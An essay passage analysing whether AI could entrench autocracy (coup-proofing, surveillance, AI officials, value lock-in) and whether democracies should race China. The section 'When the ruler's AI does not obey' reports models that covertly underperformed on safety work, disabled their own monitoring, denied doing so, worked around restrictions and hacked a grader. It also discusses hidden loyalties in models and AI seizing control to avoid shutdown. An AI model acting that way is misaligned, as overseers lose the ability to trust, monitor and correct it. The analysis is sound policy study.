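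AI might speed up the medicine. The rest of this section covers what AI could do about h and about the successions that still have to happen.

### Watching the officials

An officer who wants to mount a coup has to sound out other officers, and any of them might report him. If a plot needs 12 people and each recruit has a 10% chance of giving it away, it stays secret with a probability of

0.9¹² ≈ 0.28

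If AI reads everyone's messages and detects who has started to meet whom, raising the chance of exposure to 30% per recruit, the plot stays secret only about 1% of the time.

Surveillance should work better against elites than against the public, because there are so few of them. If the system watches 5,000 senior officials and wrongly flags 1%, that makes 50 loyal people, few enough for investigators to examine each case properly. But if the ruler arrests people before investigating, officials who have seen innocent colleagues disappear may decide that a coup is safer than waiting. A bodyguard who acts alone would also be hard to stop, because there would be no conversations with conspirators to intercept.

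The person who runs an autocrat's AI surveillance system could turn against him. Kim Jae-gyu headed South Korea's intelligence agency when he shot President Park Chung-hee at dinner in 1979. An AI system would need a much smaller staff than Kim's agency had, but a person would still decide what it looks for and see its warnings first. That person could delete a warning about himself and forge one about a rival.

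Dictators have traditionally dealt with this by setting up several secret police forces that spy on each other. AI would make it cheap to run five such systems instead of two, each under a different chief. The ruler would then have five streams of accusations to judge. He could ask another AI to sort them, but the people who maintain that AI would become the most dangerous people in the country. He would still be better off than before, with perhaps a few dozen people to worry about instead of thousands, but he would have to judge those few dozen correctly.

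### Forces that obey a code

A second remedy is to build drones and robots that act only on orders carrying the right cryptographic code. A colonel without the code could not turn a brigade of these machines against the palace. Governments already protect some nuclear weapons in a similar way.

A ruler with an army of machines could lose control of it to anyone who obtained the codes. In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials, including the heads of the army and the KGB, confined Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and took away his nuclear briefcase. Their coup failed within three days, partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. If the army had consisted of machines and the plotters had obtained the codes, they would not have needed anyone's consent. Most of the people who could attempt a coup today would be unable to attempt one against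 such a system, but the rest would be much more likely to succeed.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that anyone seizing power has so far needed many people to cooperate, and that AI could do those people's work. It describes three dangers: AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with a secret loyalty built in by their makers, and a small group having sole access to the most powerful AI. Its main concern is that heads of government or AI company executives could take over a democracy. But an autocracy that has made its army, police and civil service loyal to one command has already done most of what a plotter would need to do to prepare a coup.

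The ruler could divide the code that commands the army among five officials so that any three can give orders, but any three could then depose him. If all five have to agree, one death or refusal paralyses the army. If he keeps the whole code to himself, nobody is in command when he falls ill. In March 1953 Stalin lay helpless on the floor for hours after a stroke because his guards were afraid to go into his room. If he alone had been able to command the state's weapons, it would have been defenceless during those hours. The ruler therefore has to give somebody a spare code, which in effect makes that person his designated successor.

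The ruler could try to limit what the spare code does, for example by making it work only after a delay or only for defence against foreigners. This would help, as long as he trusts the engineers who wrote the limits.

### Replacing the officials

The most thorough way for a ruler to guard against disloyal officials is to replace them with AI. A ruler has to share power because his household is too small to run the state, but with enough AI, it could. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that human officials always have some aims of their own, such as survival and status, whereas developers who knew how to instil goals reliably could build AI that pursued only the intended ones. They could test the AI in thousands of simulated crises, including ones designed to tempt it into disloyalty, and might be able to read its reasoning directly. For many jobs, they could also periodically reset it to a tested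 state.

This would change how autocracies work. Svolik's count would lose most of its relevance if hardly any insiders were left. The paper argues only about what would be feasible with enough time and effort, and it acknowledges that people currently know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling each other. If the ruler fails to control the AI, it might end his rule, but that would not free his subjects.

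If an autocrat succeeds in replacing officials with AI, the people who train, test and update the AI take the place of the old elite. Human officials have different loyalties, so a plotter has to win them over a few at a time. Copies of one model all share whatever loyalty its developers gave it, so an engineer who secretly trained the model to serve a plotter would gain the loyalty of every AI official at once.

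*AGI and Lock-in* suggests having many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds judge a question separately and going with the majority. This is a good defence against random errors, but it does nothing about a flaw that all the systems share because the same team trained them. The ruler could hire rival teams to build separate models and inspect each other's work, though this would be less efficient. The teams would have to be very good, since a hidden loyalty might affect a model's behaviour only in the rare situation that its author had in mind.

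Later generations of AI could also take over the training and inspection. Nobody would then be left to organise a coup, provided the first generation was genuinely loyal and its loyalty was passed down correctly. Until that happens, the ruler depends on a small group of very clever people who know exactly how the system works.

The old elite might resist. Generals who saw the first robot divisions arrive would understand that they were about to lose their usefulness and their protection, but they would still command human soldiers for a few more years. A ruler could offer them a share of the new wealth, but they would know he could take it back once the machines were ready. Citizens distrust an elite's concessions for the same reason. This risk would give the generals a good reason to act before the robots were ready, though AI surveillance might prevent them.

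### Enforcing the ruler's will after death

Several Qing emperors of China named their heirs in secret to avoid creating a rival. The Kangxi emperor had named a crown prince, deposed him, restored him and deposed him again, while his other sons fought over the succession. From 1723 Yongzheng, the son who won, kept the name of his own heir sealed in a box behind a tablet in the palace, with a second copy elsewhere for comparison. His successors used some form of this method until the middle of the nineteenth century.

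AI could do this better than a box. It could keep the heir's name secret, confirm that the ruler was dead, and transfer the command codes to the heir within seconds. This would solve the crown-prince problem, because nobody could court an heir whose identity was unknown. It would also solve the coordination problem, because nobody would gain by fighting a successor who already controlled the army. An heir who would once have been weak because he had merely inherited power would have all the force he needed. Of the four remedies, this one seems likely to add the most to what rulers can already do.

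An AI system designed to transfer control to a ruler's named successor would still need reliable evidence that the ruler had died. China's first emperor died on a journey in 210 BC. His chief minister and a palace official hid the death, forged an order telling the eldest son to kill himself, and put a younger son on the throne. The dynasty fell about three years later. A cryptographic signature is far harder to forge than an edict, but a doctor or technician who controlled the sensors could report a living ruler dead, or hide a ruler's death and govern in his name. Anyone able to update the system could also change the named successor.

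Once in charge, the heir has the same power and can change or drop the rule for the next succession. The ruler can prevent this only by making the system impossible to alter, but then nobody can correct it if he has chosen badly or the world changes unexpectedly.

Some writers go further and suppose there would be no human heir. 80,000 Hours describes a dictator who gives an AI full control of the army, surveillance and cyber defences so that it can keep pursuing his goals after he dies. (The next section discusses whether it could keep those goals unchanged.) This would remove the problem of succession, because no person would take his place. But the people around the ruler would have to let him install a system that shut them and their children out of power for ever, and they would have the best opportunity to sabotage it.

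80,000 Hours guesses that such a dictator would have about a 5% chance of entrenching his rule lastingly, assuming that this is technically possible and he tries. The estimate is low partly because the organisation expects the rest of the world to resist, so it should be higher if the autocracy had already subdued the rest of the world.

### China's missing heir

Xi Jinping is 73 and has no publicly recognised successor. His two predecessors' successors were apparent years in advance. Hu Jintao joined the Communist Party's top committee ten years before he became leader in 2002, and Xi joined it five years before he took over in 2012. Xi did not promote an apparent successor to the committee at the party congresses of 2017 or 2022, and in 2018 he had the limit on presidential terms abolished. The next congress is due in 2027.

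Mao Zedong's experience may help explain his reluctance. Mao's first chosen heir, Liu Shaoqi, died in detention after Mao turned on him. The second, Lin Biao, died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing the country, after what the government called a plot to kill Mao. The third, Hua Guofeng, took over in 1976, arrested Mao's widow and her allies within a month, and soon lost power to Deng Xiaoping. The party stayed in control throughout, but under Deng it dropped much of what Mao had stood for.

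Xi has recently had trouble with his generals. In October 2025 China's defence ministry announced that the party had expelled nine senior officers. They included He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and Miao Hua, who had been responsible for the army's political loyalty. In January 2026 the ministry said that Zhang Youxia, the highest-ranking general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, were under investigation. This left only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, the officer in charge of discipline, from the seven-man commission formed in 2022.

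Outsiders can't tell how far corruption, disloyalty or rivalry explains Xi's removal of the generals. They were removed without visible resistance, which suggests that Xi's hold on the army is strong and that surveillance already makes it very hard for officers to organise. But Xi had approved all their promotions, and several seemed to be his own men. Although this elite is one of the most closely watched in the world, he came to distrust some of its members and had to replace them with people he knew less well.

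With better AI, Xi would probably have found out sooner. AI could eventually replace some of these generals, but he would then need engineers he trusted more than them. China currently has no robot army and no sealed choice of successor that a machine could enforce. The record of other party regimes suggests that if Xi died in office, the Communist Party would very probably still be in power a year later. That record is a much weaker guide to who would lead the party or what that person would want.

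## Whether a regime without rivals could last indefinitely

Nothing at home ended the Chinese Communist Party's rule after Mao, consistent with premise 4, but the party's aims drifted, contrary to premise 5. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asked why such regimes soften and whether one that ruled the whole world would still do so.

### A world with nothing to envy

Totalitarian governments try to control nearly everything their subjects do, but the main ones of the twentieth century did not keep it up for long. In chapter extracts posted on the economics blog Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. He thinks successors were the weak point. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from 80,000 Hours, summarises his argument that successors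 loosened their grip partly because they knew how much better off people were in freer countries.

A totalitarian state that keeps its future leaders ignorant of life abroad falls behind its rivals in technology and weapons. It therefore has to let some of them look abroad, and those people may lose faith in the regime. A world government would have no rivals to fall behind, and its officials would have no richer neighbour to envy.

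Boris Yeltsin, for example, visited a supermarket near Houston in September 1989 and later wrote that the full shelves had made him despair for the Soviet people. Just over two years later, as president of Russia, he banned the Communist Party. He had fallen out with the party's leaders before the visit, though, so it was at most part of the reason.

If Caplan is right, winning abroad makes a regime safer at home, so premise 5 becomes more likely once premises 1 to 3 are true. The winner would not need to rule other countries directly. If it only demanded deference, as Moscow did from Finland, its elite could still see prosperous democracies abroad, but the regime could now isolate its elite from them without being overtaken by a rival.

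The argument's weakness is that successors also soften for domestic reasons. After years of fearing that Stalin would have them shot, the men around him wanted a system in which losing an argument was not fatal. Caplan himself suggests in *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* that one reason for Deng's pragmatism was that Red Guards had crippled his son. In the same post, he argues that revolutions bring fanatics to power, while settled regimes attract cautious careerists, who eventually outnumber the believers. A world government would attract careerists too. Exposure to richer countries also doesn't reliably soften leaders. Kim Jong Un, for example, went to school in Switzerland and still runs a repressive dictatorship.

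On Econlib (2008), Caplan also warned that countries might unite voluntarily against an exaggerated danger and unintentionally prepare the way for totalitarian rule. His 5% estimate for a lasting totalitarian world government covers every route, including this one, so it is not an estimate of the risk from losing an AI race.

### The case that permanence is feasible

A regime run by AI could also do without the careerists. *AGI and Lock-in* makes the fullest case that such a regime could keep the same aims for millions of years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that it could store its aims without error, build AI that pursued them, and suppress everyone who might interfere.

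Writing preserves a regime's aims poorly, because it records what the founders said but not what they would have said about something new. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about genetic engineering. A future regime could instead store a mind, such as a digital copy of a founder's brain, if that becomes possible, or an AI that had talked through thousands of difficult cases with the founders.

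Keeping the file intact is the easy part. Suppose each bit in a copy has a 1% chance of going wrong between inspections, which is far worse than real hardware. If the regime keeps 25 copies and restores each bit to the majority value, a bit ends up wrong only when at least 13 copies fail at once. The chance of that is about

(25 choose 13) × 0.01¹³ ≈ 5 × 10⁻²⁰

A model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly 2 × 10¹³ bits at one byte per parameter, so the chance of a single error anywhere in the model is about one in a million per inspection. More copies would reduce that chance further. This estimate holds only if the copies fail independently, so the regime would have to keep them far apart. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

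To suppress challengers, the regime could in the extreme case assign one human-level AI to watch each person. The paper estimates that computing power comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. For about 8 billion people, that comes to

8 billion × $10 × 8,760 hours ≈ $700 trillion a year

or about six times what the world produces. To bring the bill down to 1% of world output, computing would have to become about 600 times cheaper. The paper gives a historical range of 6-fold to 300-fold per decade, so this would take somewhere between 11 and 36 years, or less if AI made the world much richer. The regime probably wouldn't need to go so far. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power, or leaving for parts of space that it did not control.

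Natural disasters are a smaller problem than they might seem. Ord puts the risk that one permanently ruins civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a civilisation as fragile as ours would have a 37% chance of surviving them for a million years. But large asteroids and volcanic eruptions do most of their damage by blocking sunlight, and machines could run on nuclear power until the sky cleared.

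### What the argument assumes

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume a regime that already has uncontested military and economic dominance and wants to keep it. They also assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They leave open whether permanence would be possible as soon as such AI existed, since the regime might need more time to make its systems stable.

| Step | Main requirement | Their confidence |
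|---|---|---|
| Storing the aims | Many separate copies | Solid |
| Getting AI to pursue them | Alignment that lasts | Somewhat less certain |
| Suppressing challengers | Dominance from the start | Solid |

On the middle step, they think it more likely than not that a regime could eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, but they admit they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a regime could last that long by letting nothing change. The odds of lasting a trillion years depend heavily on aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society that stable is possible.

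A regime's leaders might not want to do these things even if they could. Perhaps hardly anyone would build an institution that they could not change if they changed their minds. *Weak point in "most important century"*, by Karnofsky, also gives a general reason to expect that somebody eventually will. A free society could become locked in during any year, and it would then never become free again. If the chance of this is 0.1% a year, the cumulative chance is 63% after 1,000 years and over 99% after 5,000. However, this is only an argument that something will become permanent, and it could just as well be a constitution that guarantees elections.

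### Old instructions in a new world

The Soviet Union preserved Lenin about as thoroughly as it could, embalming his body and publishing his works in 55 volumes, but its leaders still wanted different things from his writings. Stalin cited Lenin when he abolished private farming, and Gorbachev cited him when he brought back private business.

Stored minds are meant to solve this problem. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill compares an AI that enforces a constitution to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant. The regime would also periodically reload the original AI to check that newer systems still followed the constitution.

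A stored mind would still have to learn what had changed before it could apply old instructions. Suppose a regime's founder left an instruction to keep the nation united, and three centuries later a third of its people live on Mars and another third exist only as software. The stored mind's view of who belongs to the nation may depend on who tells it the history, so the official who writes the summary could have more influence than the founder. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends waking many copies, giving each the evidence in a different order, and letting them argue. This should make the result much less arbitrary, but if the copies still disagree, somebody has to decide which ones to obey.

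Copies of a human ruler might be especially quarrelsome, because each would care about its own comfort and status. A hundred copies of a dictator who is used to obeying nobody may not work well together as a committee.

The regime could give one central body the job of interpretation, to keep its AIs in different places from slowly developing different values and fighting over them. But anyone who captured that body would control the regime. The paper suggests having several interpreters who settle their differences before anyone acts, which makes capture harder but deadlock more likely.

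Factions would have the most reason to fight before the regime stored anything, because the losers could not hope for another chance when the next ruler died. This would give generals a second reason to act early, in addition to the threat of being replaced by robots.

### Drift, and what it costs to stop it

Storing an AI perfectly does not stop it from changing its mind for reasons that seem good to it. An AI that runs a country has to keep learning, and if its values are connected to its other habits of thought, as people's seem to be, learning may change them.

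Frequent resets work well against accidental changes in individual AIs. If one AI official in a thousand has come to pity the prisoners, the regime can restore it to last month's version. But resets won't stop a discovery that affects every copy in the same way. Suppose that any AI that studies animal minds closely enough concludes that suffering matters more than the regime's founders thought. Each restored copy will reach the same conclusion when it repeats the research.

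Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that a sufficiently cautious regime could keep its AI away from such ideas by stopping research in philosophy and, if that wasn't enough, new technology and social change as well. They add that if every open-minded institution would eventually come to similar moral views, only institutions that refused to think about some questions could keep their original aims. People living under the regime could therefore hope that it stays curious, because its aims might then change.

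A regime that stopped all change would give up new medicine and wealth, and it could not fix weaknesses it had not yet found. The paper mentions that Japan almost completely suppressed guns during its long isolation, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The government that had kept the country closed fell 15 years later. A world regime would have no foreign fleet to fear, so stagnation would be far safer for it. The danger would come from a secret group that kept inventing after everyone else had stopped.

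In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortal machines would have stable values. He points out that firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely and still change what they value. Software doesn't age either, yet it "consistently rots". He concludes that permanence would require a power to somehow stabilize its values before taking over the world. He thinks this plausible only if a single AI got far ahead of everyone else, which he does not expect.

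The examples are weaker than they look. Nations change largely because people die and others replace them, which an AI government could avoid. Software usually rots because the machines and programs around it change. An old program still runs on a simulated copy of its original computer, so a regime that controlled the software's surroundings could prevent the rot, but only by accepting the stagnation just described. Hanson's doubt about the takeover is more serious, but it is an objection to premise 1 and should not be counted again here.

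Karnofsky, answering an earlier criticism on Hanson's blog, says advanced technology could remove some sources of change by ending ageing, stopping one generation from replacing another, and giving governments much closer control of events. It would not necessarily end competition between societies, which could keep forcing them to change, so the lack of rivals matters a great deal to the argument. Karnofsky is far from confident about any of this and calls it one of the less developed parts of his case.

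The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, in *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, argues on evolutionary grounds that such a regime would not last forever. People under the regime would go on having children, and any inherited trait that helped them evade control would spread, just as traits that help prey escape predators do. An AI with fixed aims could not adapt in response, and sooner or later its subjects would find a weakness. An AI that could adapt would keep up with them, but Miller thinks its aims would then change too, so the original regime would not be permanent.

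Biological evolution is slow. A hundred human generations take about 2,500 years, while an AI could revise its methods every week. People replying to Miller add that a regime could breed or engineer its subjects to be docile, and that animals' bodies have kept their cells under control for hundreds of millions of years, although animals still get cancer and all of them die. Miller asks why a regime that could automate everything would keep docile people at all. If it didn't, the result would be extinction instead of permanent oppression.

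The dilemma also depends on the assumption that aims and methods must change together. An immune system makes new antibodies against each new infection while still protecting the same body. It is unsettled whether an AI could likewise learn new ways to catch dissidents without rethinking why it was catching them, which is the same question as whether learning causes drift. If an AI's methods can change without changing its aims, Miller's objection mostly fails. If they can't, the objection is strong over the million-year periods that would make a small risk of defeat outweigh nearly everything else.

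### When the ruler's AI does not obey

An autocrat who wants AI to carry out his aims indefinitely has to solve the alignment problem, and nobody has yet. The American companies with the best models had plenty of trouble with them in 2026. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model quietly did worse work when a task looked like safety research. It completed about 10% of the graded items, compared with 16% on matched tasks presented as research into making AI more capable. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them, including one that then denied doing so. Anthropic, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), found that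 Claude had acted on real websites without authorisation, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped.

None of these agents was trying to seize power, and their successors may be more reliable. But a regime that relied on AI to guard its aims would need the monitoring to work, and some of these agents failed at monitoring. The regime would also have to notice if an AI official was secretly working slowly, as human officials have often done to resist bad orders.

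*AGI and Lock-in* argues that a dominant regime would face a relatively easy version of the alignment problem. Human-level AI would be enough, so the regime would not have to control anything much smarter than its inspectors. It could use slow, resource-intensive methods because it could ban any faster AI that might compete. The AI's values would only have to be close to the ruler's, since an AI that roughly shared his values and never changed might serve him better than a succession of human heirs.

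However, the regime would gain all three advantages only after winning. To win the race, it would probably have had to build the most powerful AI it could, as fast as it could, with rivals close behind, so it would face the hard form of the alignment problem first. Unsolved alignment is a real obstacle to a permanent autocracy, especially while the regime is still trying to become dominant.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that failure to solve alignment would more likely leave misaligned AI ruling the world than restore ordinary human politics. By the time an AI system stopped obeying, the regime might have given it control of the army, the police and the factories. The ruler would have nobody left to send against it, and his subjects would have no weapons. An AI with almost any aims of its own would have a reason to keep the weapons and the electricity supply, because people who regained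 them might switch it off.

There are exceptions. If the AI was visibly unreliable early on, a prudent autocrat would keep human officers and officials, and so would still face the coups and revolts they make possible. If the AI broke down without pursuing any goal, people might also have a chance to take control, provided they could still feed themselves.

An AI might also disobey out of something like conscience. OpenAI found that Astra's poor work was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, and said that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. An autocrat's AI might learn similar scruples from the human writing it was trained on. His engineers would try hard to remove them, though, and an AI that overthrew him on principle would not necessarily hand power to the public.

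### Holding on to the stars

A regime that avoided these problems would still have to leave Earth to last for billions of years, and its position might then become even harder to change. In Forethought's newsletter, MacAskill argues that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could hold them indefinitely. Owners might trade or give away some stars, but the final distribution would depend heavily on who owned which stars at the start. Davidson makes a similar point about the solar system. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a race for resources beyond Earth among the developments that could soon force hard-to-reverse decisions.

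Distance is the main reason to expect defenders to have the advantage. The nearest star is 4.2 light-years away, so a fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 42 years to arrive, and the defenders could use those years to prepare. A small projectile moving at nearly the speed of light is more dangerous. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous review of an essay by Beren Millidge, describes his proposal to push such projectiles off course with lasers during the 4,000 seconds that one moving at 90% of light speed needs to cross a light-hour. But light from that distance takes 3,600 seconds to reach the target. If D is the distance at which the defender first sees the projectile, v its speed and c the speed of light, the warning time is

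D/v − D/c = 4,000 − 3,600 = 400 seconds

The defender would have to spot it ten light-hours away, more than twice as far out as Neptune, to get the full 4,000 seconds. According to the review, several steps of Millidge's argument fail, though the conclusion may still be right. It is a weak source, but nobody has fought a war in space that could settle the question.

Strong defences would also help the regime's opponents. If a colony four light-years away rebelled, the capital would not hear about it for four years and could not get a fleet there for decades, and the colony would have the defender's advantage. The regime would therefore have to be sure of its AI colonists' loyalty before they left. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests sending every expedition out with identical, stable values and a fixed procedure for settling disputes if their descendants ever met. The regime would also have to stop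 everyone else from leaving, because dissidents who reached an empty star system first might be able to hold it for as long as the regime held the rest.

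## Whether the risk of permanence justifies racing

If permanent defeat by an autocracy is possible but far from certain, that risk alone does not justify racing, because racing can also cause permanent losses. A democracy in a hurry might lose control of its AI, or give a few people so much power that voters never get it back. People usually defend racing by saying that a democracy can repair the damage it does to itself, whereas nobody could repair a defeat by an autocracy, but these losses would be both self-inflicted and permanent. Racing makes sense only if it lowers the chance of permanent defeat by more than it raises the chance of these other permanent losses.

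### The comparison in numbers

Let D be the number of percentage points by which racing lowers the chance of defeat, q the chance that a defeat would be permanent, and R the number of points that racing adds to the chance of permanent loss by other routes. Racing pays if

q × D > R

In an invented example, racing cuts the chance of defeat from 20% to 10%. It also adds 2 points of risk from uncontrolled AI or entrenched power at home. It then pays only if

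q > 2 / 10 = 20%

| Change to the example | D | R | Racing pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Racing cuts the chance of defeat to 5% | 15 | 2 | 13% |
| Racing cuts it only to 15% | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Racing cuts it only to 18% | 2 | 2 | never |
| Racing adds half a point of other risk | 10 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Racing adds 5 points of other risk | 10 | 5 | 50% |

The chance of defeat affects the case for racing only through D. Evidence that China might well win does not by itself show that racing would make that much less likely.

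If defeat means that premises 1 to 3 have come true, q is the chance that premises 4 and 5 also hold. If someone gives each a 50% chance, q is 25%, which is just enough to justify racing in the example. At 40% each, q is 16%, which is too low. 80,000 Hours guessed that a dictator would have a 5% chance of lasting entrenchment. If q were 5%, racing would be justified only if it added less than half a percentage point of other risk. But that guess assumed that the rest of the world would resist, so q should be higher after a defeat.

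This comparison ignores temporary defeats, which would also be terrible. If a temporary defeat is a tenth as bad as a permanent one, the threshold falls from 20% to about 11%. A tenth is reasonable for someone who cares mainly about the next few generations, but far too high for someone who cares about the next several million years.

The comparison also treats all permanent losses as equally bad. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If all the added risk came from losing control of AI, and such a loss of control were twice as bad as permanent defeat, the threshold would double to 40%.

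### How much risk racing adds

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five largely independent ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe:

- AI escapes human control.
- People misuse AI that obeys them.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival's AI project.
- One disruption after another weakens society until it collapses.
- People gradually hand over power to AI without anyone intending it.

Better alignment directly addresses only the first. If racing added half a point to each, R would be 2.5 and the threshold 25%. But the paper counts anything as bad as 100 million deaths as a catastrophe. A war could kill that many without permanently taking away the survivors' freedom, so only part of this risk belongs in R.

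The paper also explains why speed makes AI harder to control. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also much less useful if a company that finds such behaviour carries on for fear of falling behind.

Defenders of racing can reply that R has to account for what the rival would do. If a democracy slows down and an autocracy takes the lead, the uncontrolled AI may come from the autocracy. Anthropic says only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of last year. It also cites a test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. But these figures are mostly about misuse, and American companies have had trouble controlling their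 AI too. Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an American lead carries a 5% risk of uncontrolled AI if the United States races and 3% if it doesn't, and that racing cuts the chance of a Chinese lead from 20% to 10%. Racing then increases the total risk unless a Chinese lead carries a risk above 21%, more than four times that of an American lead won by racing. Someone who believes China would be that much more careless should favour racing even if losing the race would not be permanent.

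### Entrenchment in the country that wins

A democracy that wins the race may not be able to repair the damage it has done to itself. It would have no foreign rival to fear, and its army and civil service might be made up of machines. A small group that seized the government with AI's help would inherit these advantages, so it would be about as hard to remove as a victorious autocrat.

This changes the comparison. Let L be the points of risk that racing adds from uncontrolled AI, and T the points it adds from a takeover at home. If a takeover at home is as likely to be permanent as a foreign defeat, racing pays when

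q × D > L + q × T

If racing adds no risk of uncontrolled AI, L is zero and q cancels out. The case for racing then depends only on whether it prevents more foreign defeats than it causes takeovers at home. So the claim that AI makes dictatorship permanent strengthens the case for racing when we compare defeat with uncontrolled AI, but not when we compare a foreign dictatorship with a domestic one.

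The best reply is that courts, elections and divided power make a takeover less likely in a democracy. An autocrat already commands the army, the police and the courts, whereas an American president who wanted the same power would have to get past judges, Congress, fifty state governments, the press and several competing AI companies. Elections are also held on fixed dates, so cancelling one would alert the public.

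This is a good reason to think that T is well below D. It is less convincing about repair, because institutions that could have prevented a takeover may be useless once it has succeeded. They may also fail to prevent some steps towards a takeover. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record every conversation in a public place. AI could use the recordings to work out how loyal each citizen was. He suggests new civil-liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment, and notes that some democracies' safeguards are already eroding.

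Amodei's rule against tools that would make democracies more like their adversaries would help, because a small group would need mass surveillance and propaganda to find and discourage its opponents. But the rule allows autonomous weapons, and an army that needs no soldiers would let a president ignore a court. Amodei's main fear about such weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", and he suggests oversight by branches of government other than the executive.

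He also names AI companies as a danger, because they own the data centres, understand the models best and can influence huge numbers of users. He thinks they could publicly promise not to do certain things, such as stockpiling military hardware.

The rule would be hardest to keep in a close race, because a government that believes defeat would be permanent has a strong reason to adopt whatever its rival has adopted and to describe it as temporary.

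### Racing compared with cooperation

The analysis so far holds the rival's behaviour fixed, but one country's decision to race may influence the other's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat this as a game in which two countries each choose to race or hold back. The table gives one country's payoffs.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | Its rival races alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
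| After the paper's changes | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get if neither raced. The paper lowers the payoff when both race because of the five dangers, and the payoff for racing alone because a small lead may not bring a decisive advantage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance, because in the second row a country still never does worse by racing, and it does better if its rival races. Their argument therefore depends on their further claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race.

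The payoffs give an idea of how much less likely. If the rival races with probability p when the country races and s when it holds back, the average payoffs are

- racing: 3 − 2p
- holding back: 3 − 3s

Holding back is better than racing if the rival's chance of racing against an opponent that holds back is less than two-thirds of its chance of racing against one that races. If the second chance is 90%, for example, the first must be below 60%. The paper warns that only the order of its payoffs matters, so the 60% is an illustration. It also argues that cooperation has its own benefits, such as shared safety research. If these raised the payoff for mutual restraint to 4, the limit in this example would be 70%.

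It is unclear how much American restraint would influence China. The paper, from July 2025, cites research that found no good evidence that China was racing to build human-level AI. Scott Alexander, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, also thought Beijing planned to follow closely and get ahead in applications such as robots and drones. If so, America might keep its lead for some time even if it slowed down. But China could change its plans if it saw a chance to win, and AI now speeds up AI research far more than it did in 2025.

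Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want agreements backed by inspections and penalties rather than trust alone. They are unsure whether a country should race if its rival is certain to do so. They also admit that few concrete proposals exist for penalties strong enough to stop a country that expects a decisive advantage from cheating.

### Whether a large lead makes caution possible

Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that a close race pushes companies to release models before taking sensible precautions, and makes governments reluctant to regulate. A lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies time to set rules. It would also give Washington more leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade.

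The case for racing depends largely on how the leader gets its lead. Export controls slow the rival down without making American companies less careful, so they could reduce the chance of defeat while adding little to the risk of uncontrolled AI. Speeding up American development increases that risk immediately, and the leader may not use its lead to be more careful later.

The evidence from 2026 on whether leaders use a lead this way is mixed. American companies were months ahead of China and still competed hard with each other. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls this an outright race for market share and investors' money. A bigger lead over China would not end that race. But Anthropic did delay its next frontier model, which it could hardly have done if it had been about to lose its lead.

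A large lead can also frighten the country that is behind. Bauschard cites a warning from 2025 that if China thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American projects before the advantage became lasting. He writes that the lead "could look like a closing window" to Beijing. The Cairo Review also argues that the winner-takes-all view of AI makes war more likely. Chinese leaders may believe American leaders who say in public that the loser can never recover.

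### The proposals to slow down

Pacing, a middle course, means slowing development without stopping it. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. He thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the risks.

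*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turns this into an outline for legislation that includes risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. To slow down AI that builds its own successors, companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic already uses a 14-day version internally. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI also wants to pace development.

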